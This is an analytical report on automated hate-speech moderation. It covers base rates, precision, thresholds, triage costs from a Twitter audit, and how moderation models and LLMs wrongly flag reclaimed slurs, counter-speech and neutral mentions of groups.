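When about three posts in a thousand are hateful, a moderator that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless posts raises roughly four false alarms for every hateful post it catches. A model can therefore do well on a balanced test set and still be unfit to remove posts automatically. Using the model to rank posts for human reviewers works better, but it helps least with the kinds of hate to which the model gives low scores.

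### The base-rate calculation

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all posts that the moderator flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average across eight languages on Twitter, 0.29% of posts were hateful. At that rate, 1,000,000 posts would include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 harmless ones. A moderator with a recall of 0.80 would catch 2,320 of the hateful posts. If its false-positive rate were 1%, it would also flag 9,971 harmless posts, so its precision would be 19% (2,320 of 12,291 flagged posts).

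| Base rate | False-positive rate | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 1% | 2,320 | 9,971 | 19% |
| 0.29% | 0.1% | 2,320 | 997 | 70% |
| 50% | 1% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The moderator performs equally well in the first and last rows, and only the mix of posts differs. To reach 90% precision on the platform with the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,900 harmless posts.

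Current models can be very far from that. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowdworkers' labels on 1.25 million news comments, of which 7.6% were toxic. The model caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the others, for a precision of 22%. At a base rate of 0.29%, the same error rates would give a precision of 1%. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech, so a model might raise fewer false alarms when detecting only hate speech. But GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a false-positive rate of about 2% and a recall of 24% on election tweets, would still have a precision of only about 3% at this base rate.

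Whether such a moderator is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the first row of the table, the moderator flags 4.3 harmless posts for every hateful post it catches. Removing every flagged post then does more good than harm only if leaving a hateful post up is more than 4.3 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used a similar cost formula to compare models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% of the harmful items and had the lowest cost in most situations. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% but raised fewer false alarms, so it had a lower cost than Qwen2.5-32B when harmful content made up 5% or less of the total. At a base rate of 0.29%, flagging nothing would have a lower cost than using either model unless a miss were about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Many of the items are requests to chatbots,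 so the exact figures may not apply to social media posts.

### What happens to benchmark scores

*HateDay* measured how much detection performance drops from test sets to ordinary tweets, using average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on tweets sampled at random from one day.

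Some of this drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer in the tweet samples. A model that scored posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful, which is above 50% on HateCheck and below 2% in every sample of tweets. Real posts are also harder to judge than HateCheck's short, clear sentences.

An LLM's score can drop just as sharply. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on Nigerian tweets without giving it examples. Its average precision was 60.3% on a set in which half the tweets were hateful, but 3.1% on random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful.

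An operator can take recall and the false-positive rate from a benchmark and use the formula to estimate precision on a real feed. The estimate is less reliable the less the benchmark resembles that feed. The 2023 Reddit study by Kumar and colleagues offers a rough check. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 83% and a recall of 43% on a test set in which human moderators had removed half of the comments. The researchers then tested it on new comments from 62 communities, where moderators removed about 2% on average. According to the formula, the lower share of removed comments alone would reduce precision to about 9%. Precision actually fell to 6.2% and recall to 29%, while accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

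The 6.2% figure probably understates precision, because Reddit's moderators overlook many comments that break their rules. In an earlier project, an automated tool flagged comments that moderators had left up, and the moderators said they would have removed 95% of them. A test against a platform's own decisions can therefore understate precision on that platform, although a benchmark score can overstate it.

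### The same sum for one kind of hate

If sexist or election-related posts made up a tenth of all hate, there would be 290 of them in the million. An operator could prompt the moderator to flag only that kind. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the moderator would catch 232 of these posts and wrongly flag 9,997 others, a precision of 2.3%. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be only 19%. When a kind of hate is a tenth as common, the false-positive rate has to be about a tenth as high to keep the same precision.

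The operator could instead lower the threshold of a general moderator. Suppose this raised recall on the subtype from 0.40 to 0.80 and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The moderator would catch 116 more posts of the subtype, and probably some more hate of other kinds. It would also flag 8,974 more harmless posts, or 77 for each extra post of the subtype it caught.

Checking only posts that mention the election would reduce false flags. If those make up 5% of posts and include all 290 hateful ones, the moderator would check 50,000 posts, catch the same 232 hateful ones and wrongly flag 497 others. Its precision would be 32% instead of 2.3%. This estimate is optimistic because heated but harmless political posts are probably easier to mistake for hate than posts about cooking or football. A search for election terms would also miss coded posts.

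Precision also depends on how hate speech is defined, because the definition affects the base rate. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups as hate and found an average base rate of 0.7%, while Tonneau and colleagues later followed Twitter's policy and found 0.29%. If a moderator's error rates stayed the same, raising the base rate from 0.29% to 0.7% would raise its precision from 19% to 36%. An operator whose policy protects political groups may therefore report better precision with a model that is no better at distinguishing hateful posts from others.

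### Choosing a threshold

An operator whose model gives scores can choose how to trade precision against recall. Kumar and colleagues tested this with LLMs' 1–10 toxicity ratings of 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They counted a comment as flagged if its rating reached a chosen cut-off. These are GPT-4's results, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Lowest rating flagged | Precision | Recall | Share of harmless comments flagged | Precision if 0.29% of comments were toxic |
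|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 69% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Raising the cut-off made GPT-4's flags more reliable but left more toxic comments up. At the highest cut-off, GPT-4 missed three-quarters of the toxic comments and still wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. The scale stops at 10, so an operator who needed a lower false-positive rate could not raise the cut-off further.

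The same rating also meant different things in different models. With a cut-off of 8, recall was 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for Gemini Pro. GPT-3.5 had identical results at cut-offs of 9 and 10, so its scale had even fewer usable steps. An operator would have to choose a new cut-off every time they changed models.

There are other ways to get a score from a model that normally answers only yes or no. Hu compared three:

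- The program reads the probabilities of the two possible answers, as in the formula based on p(Yes) and p(No).
- The model states its confidence in its verdict on a scale from 1 to 10.
- The program asks the same question five times and counts how often the answers agree.

For all six general-purpose models in the main comparison, answer probabilities were the best guide to which verdicts were wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a weaker guide. Some companies don't give customers the probabilities. For GPT-5.4-mini, Hu could use only the model's stated confidence.

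All six models were overconfident. Dividing a model's raw scores by a single number reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This doesn't change how the posts rank by score, though, so it can't improve the trade-off between precision and recall.

A corrected score also becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose that, on a test set where half the posts are hateful, nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 are hateful. If the base rate drops to 0.29% and the model distinguishes hateful posts from others just as well, only about one in 40 posts with that score will be hateful.

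*FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderator that scores content from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An operator can instead try every cut-off on labelled examples and keep the one with the best F1. If hate is much more common in those examples than on the platform, that cut-off will be too low for the platform and produce far more false flags than expected.

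### One day of Twitter

The best evidence about moderation on an ordinary feed comes from the audit by Tonneau and colleagues. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. For each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 favouring tweets with more likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.50).

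Of the 240,000 tweets randomly sampled in eight languages, 706 were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French, and was 0.19% in English. Scaled up, this suggests about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had deleted some of the other 20% themselves, so Twitter removed fewer than that. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and accounts, the researchers found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points more likely.

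To see whether software could do better, the researchers compared up to five widely used open hate speech classifiers per language with Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity and for attacks on identity. Perspective API ranked tweets best in all eight languages, but its average precision was only 0.11 in English and ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

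GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, even though its prompt defined hate speech, listed the protected characteristics and excluded merely offensive or political posts. The audit had no scores from the model, so it can't show whether the model's precision would have been acceptable at a stricter threshold.

Perspective API and the other classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In the example with a million posts, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 posts, about 1,450 of them hateful. Removing all 32,000 would be a mistake, because more than 95% of them are harmless. But a person who reads them would find one hateful post in every 22, compared with one in every 345 chosen at random.

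### Triage and its price

With triage, the number of posts that people can review in a day, starting with the model's highest scores, is

posts reviewed = (moderators × posts per hour × hours per day) / reviewers per post

Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three people review every tweet. Reading the top 32,000 posts in the example would take 120 moderators. At $20 an hour, they would cost $19,200 a day, or about $13 for each hateful post found. Using one reviewer per post would cost a third as much, but nobody would check that person's mistakes.

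The simulation didn't rank tweets by their hate score alone. It used

ranking score = hate score × log(1 + engagement)

where engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The aim was to reduce exposure to hate, so a tweet that many people had reacted to came first. The researchers measured success as the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that timely removal would prevent.

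They used Twitter's later reports to estimate how many of its moderators worked on hate speech. With that many moderators, triage prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with published staffing figures. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Reaching 80% would take many more people:

| Goal, across all eight languages | Moderator positions | Yearly cost | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
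|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 21,665 | about $400 million | 7.9% |
| Put 80% of hateful tweets in front of reviewers | 26,654 | about $840 million | 16.6% |

Preventing exposure is cheaper because most hateful tweets attract little attention. Two-thirds had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and about $21 million a year for German.

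The costs depend heavily on the assumptions. If one person reviewed each tweet and read 200 an hour, preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 1.3% of revenue instead of 7.9%. But the estimates leave out training, management and computing. They also assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, which is unlikely because trained annotators agree only moderately.

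Operators can't simply copy this system, because Perspective API's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. An LLM that gives scores could replace it, but the audit didn't test one for triage. In *HateDay*, two small LLMs from 2024 ranked tweets much worse than Perspective API did. For English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average precision of 4.6%, compared with 10.1% for Perspective API. Much stronger models are available now and may well rank posts better.

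### Hate that never reaches a reviewer

With triage, recall is the product of two shares:

recall = (share of hateful posts that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer recognises)

A reviewer who would recognise a coded insult to a female candidate can't act on it if the post is ranked too low to be reviewed. Suppose the top 3.2% of posts contains half of all hateful posts but only a fifth of the 290 posts in one subtype. Reviewers would see 58 posts of that subtype, and the other 232 would stay up. They would see 53% of the other hateful posts, so the gap between subtypes would remain after triage.

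*HateDay* provides some evidence that this happens. It looked at the hateful tweets that fell outside the top 1% of scores from the best model for each language or country. Hate about politics was overrepresented among these tweets in 10 of 12 samples, and hate about gender in 7 of 12. Hate about religion and race was mostly underrepresented. The result for politics is fairly consistent, but 7 of 12 is hardly more than expected by chance. These models were mostly classifiers and Perspective API, so a prompted LLM might miss different kinds of hate.

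People can catch more hate by reviewing more posts, but they would have to review a very large number. In most of the *HateDay* samples, the top-ranked 1% of tweets contained only 20–40% of the hate. To see more than 80%, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. A ranking model trained on local data can do better. In *NaijaHate*, one trained on Nigerian tweets put up to 60% of the hate in the top 1%.

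Ranking by engagement also gives a tweet with no early engagement a score of zero, however hateful it is, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. That makes sense if the goal is to limit how many people see hate, but it works badly for abuse sent directly to one person, such as a sexist reply that only the candidate reads.

An operator could set aside some reviewer time for a separate list of election posts, ranked with a prompt written for that subtype. User reports could also alert reviewers to posts that the model scored low. Neither the audit nor *HateDay* tested these options for particular subtypes.

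Reviewing random posts would reveal those the model ranks too low, but measuring recall this way is slow when the subtype is rare. If 290 posts in a million belong to the subtype, reviewers would have to read about 34,500 random posts to find ten of them.

### Is the limit money or technology?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate their resources, "not technical limits". They argue that platforms could afford enough reviewers because the cost is less than the largest fines they could face. Moderating English tweets would cost 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Germany's law at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million, more than twice the estimated cost of moderating German tweets.

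The argument is convincing for widely seen hate in English and German. It is weaker for all eight languages together, because the estimated cost of 7.9% of revenue is not significantly below the 10% limit and is above the European Union's 6% limit. The cost is also hard to separate from the technology, since people have to read more posts to find the same amount of hate when the ranking is worse. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for comparable results, partly because the software ranked Arabic tweets less well. If a model ranks a subtype of hate near the bottom, an operator might have to pay people to read most of the feed.

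The audit covers tweets from a single day, about seven weeks before the 2022 US midterm elections. The base rate of hateful tweets, their targets and the amount of engagement could all differ in the last week of a campaign. Twitter changed owners in October 2022 and has since changed its name, rules and staff, so the figures don't describe X today. The collection has 540,000 labelled tweets, but the random English sample contains only 58 hateful ones, too few to estimate how well any model finds sexist or election-related hate in English.

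## Which harmless posts are removed when a moderator is made stricter?

Many of the harmless posts that a stricter moderator removes use the same words as hate speech. They include posts that use slurs a group has reclaimed, replies that condemn hate, and neutral mentions of a group. The people who write these posts often belong to a protected group or are defending one, so some of the wrongly removed posts come from the people hate speech rules are meant to protect. Survey research cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that Black and trans users were more likely than others to have posts or accounts removed for discussing identity or justice.

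### How reliance on words causes both errors

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, lets streamers filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod's discrimination filters, set to maximum, on more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. The comments were sent in private channels where nobody else could see them. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

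| Dataset | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (real posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (sentences written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (implicit hate from Twitter) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so it did no better than blocking 41% of them at random.

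A filter that reacts mainly to certain words will miss some hateful posts and remove some harmless ones. For example, it would give the harmless invented comment "Gay teachers deserve to feel safe at school" a higher score than "People like that shouldn't be allowed near a school," also invented, because the first contains a word that often appears in abuse and the second, though hateful in context, contains no suspicious word. Any threshold low enough to block the hateful comment would also block the harmless one.

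Two experiments suggest that AutoMod works much like this. In one, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. In the other, they had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The researchers picked the phrases because they were sensitive, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat.

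AutoMod's strictest setting blocked more of the harmless sentences than its middle setting did, but it raised recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.3% to 6.4%.

Hostile users can also easily avoid the filter by disguising a sensitive term, which people who use the term innocently have no reason to do. AutoMod blocked every test sentence that contained a sensitive term in its normal spelling, but only 42% of those with a phonetic misspelling and 4% of those with some letters replaced by asterisks.

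Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and had them judge 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. All seven had higher recall and F1 than AutoMod. A moderator that reads the whole sentence can therefore catch more hate, and it should also be able to leave up more harmless posts, because both errors come from relying on individual words. The study doesn't confirm that it leaves up more harmless posts, because a model can get a higher F1 from better recall alone, and the researchers tested only AutoMod on the harmless sentences that contain sensitive phrases.

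### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because the same word can express affection or contempt depending on who uses it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts from the collection built for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. A third of the posts contain a slur for Black people (the n-word), a third contain a slur for gay men (the f-word) and a third contain a slur for women (the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and for about 59% of the posts, a majority of them judged the slur to be reclaimed.

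Four of the systems were general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four were moderation models. The systems that could answer in words had to label each use as reclaimed or derogatory. For the others, the researchers counted a flag as a "derogatory" label.

The systems' agreement with the community labels was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best reached only 0.04. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed way, though its developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots.

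The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the basic prompt didn't include this assumption. A second prompt included it and also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With that prompt, GPT-4o and two other systems got better at identifying reclaimed uses, while Llama 3.1 and another model got worse. The improvement could come from the definitions or from the information about the author, which platforms often don't have.

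For ShieldGemma, a moderation model that scores text against a written policy, Chance and Chang instead added a sentence to the policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the scores it gave posts fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). The new sentence therefore worked largely like a higher threshold, which protects reclaimed speech but also lets more real abuse through.

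Under the same policy, OpenAI's moderation model often gave reclaimed uses of slurs high scores for harassment or hate, yet gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores near zero. An operator who raised the removal threshold to avoid removing reclaimed slurs would miss even more of that sexist abuse.

Newer LLMs may classify such posts more accurately than the old ones in this study, but a post of a few words may not contain enough information to show whether its author is insulting a friend, a stranger or nobody.

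### Speech against hate

People who condemn abuse often quote it or answer in the same angry tone. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* examined this overlap using 1,343 tweets about female members of the UK Parliament, posted around political events in 2022. Annotators labelled 112 of them sexist, 108 anti-sexist (challenging sexism or arguing for equality) and the rest neither.

One of the events began when a newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner, a Labour MP, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson, then prime minister. The tweets from that month include 47 sexist and 60 anti-sexist ones. If an operator had made its moderator stricter in response to the abuse, the moderator could therefore have wrongly removed more posts defending Rayner than there were sexist posts to catch.

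Five small open-weight models sorted the tweets into the three categories. Mistral 7B did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.54. Labelling every tweet "neither" would have scored 0.30, but it would have classified 84% of the tweets correctly, slightly more than Mistral did. The models predicted sexism too often, and some of the tweets they labelled sexist were objections to sexism. One tweet said that Conservatives were terrified of an MP and had therefore "resorted to misogynist slurs".

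The study doesn't report how often the models called an anti-sexist tweet sexist, so it can't show how many posts opposing sexism would be removed. When three annotators disagreed about a tweet, the researchers also took the unusual step of keeping the least common label, to preserve minority views. If two people called a tweet neutral and one called it anti-sexist, it counted as anti-sexist, and a model that called it neutral was marked wrong. This rule probably accounts for some of the low scores.

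### Neutral mentions of a group

The most detailed evidence on neutral mentions comes from commercial moderation services, which many websites use instead of building their own. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five of them in 2024. These are the error rates on two of their four datasets:

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit): hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | HateXplain (explicit): hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged |
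|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | about 54% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

(The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33%, but that doesn't fit the published accuracy on a balanced dataset. The figure here is calculated from the accuracy.)

Four of the five services missed most of the implicit hate, and all five wrongly flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where the language is blunter. The same service can therefore seem too lenient on one set of posts and too strict on another.

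The errors also differed by target group. ToxiGen has 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Overall, the services were especially likely to flag harmless posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and they often missed hate against disabled people.

Hartmann and colleagues tested how much the name of a group matters by replacing it with the name of a dominant group and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Sentences scored 0.24 higher on average with "gay" than with "straight". With that difference, a harmless sentence that scored 0.40 when it was about straight people would score 0.64 when it was about gay people, which is above a threshold of 0.5. The differences were small for women, and sentences about Latinx people mostly scored slightly lower than those about white people.

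Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged posts and sorted them by the likely reason for the error. The shares varied by service:

| Kind of wrongly flagged post | Lowest and highest share |
|---|---|
| Describes hateful views or events without endorsing them | 9–35% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 6–27% |
| Condemns or answers hate | 6–9% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur or a harmless word that looks like one | 0–10% |

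These shares depend on what the datasets contain, so the low figure for reclaimed slurs may only mean that few posts included them. The researchers also considered 2–13% of the posts labelled harmless to be hateful.

Changing the threshold would help some of these services but not others. On ToxiGen, Perspective API was right only 62% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate with a moderate number of false flags. Google's service had an AUC of 0.52 on HateXplain, so no threshold would have made it useful there.

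Current LLMs may be less likely to flag a post just because it names a group, since most of the false flags that all four models shared in Wang and Song's identity-swap test were on real abuse.

### Which error matters more?

Some people think it is more important to catch hate speech than to avoid removing harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues review research linking hate speech to discrimination and violence, and finding that people who feel unprotected may leave a platform. On this view, lenient moderation restricts speech too, because it drives the targets of hate out of the conversation. A platform also can't undo the effect of a threat someone has already read, whereas it can restore a post it removed by mistake.

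Others worry more about wrongful removal. People whose posts are removed may start to censor themselves, as disabled users have done after platforms took down posts about disability. Removing replies to hate silences the people best placed to answer it. The platform itself causes the harm of wrongful removal, whereas hateful posts are written by other users. Because hateful posts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean several wrongful removals for every hateful post caught.

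The two positions lead to different thresholds. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, M the harm of leaving a hateful post up, and W the harm of removing a harmless one. Removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up if

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

Someone who considers a miss four times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove every post whose probability of being hate speech is above 0.2. If they consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.8. Both thresholds require probabilities that are accurate for the platform's own mix of posts, and a model's raw scores usually aren't.

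A single value for W also hides who is harmed. AutoMod blocked 16% of the harmless comments across the four datasets but nearly all the harmless sentences with sensitive phrases. An operator who saw only the 16% figure could believe that wrongful removals were fairly uncommon, while people who discuss their own identity could hardly post. Measuring wrongful removal therefore requires a separate false-positive rate for reclaimed slurs, replies to hate and neutral mentions, just as measuring misses requires a separate recall for each subtype of hate.

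The two sides can agree on more if a flag doesn't lead straight to removal. Platforms can also hold a post for review, add a warning or stop recommending it. If the post is harmless, these actions usually do less harm than deleting it. A smaller W justifies a lower threshold, so an operator could send posts to reviewers at 0.2 and remove them automatically only at 0.8 or higher. Holding a post still does some harm, especially during an election. A reply that condemns a sexist smear against a candidate may not appear until after the vote if a reviewer takes two days to approve it.
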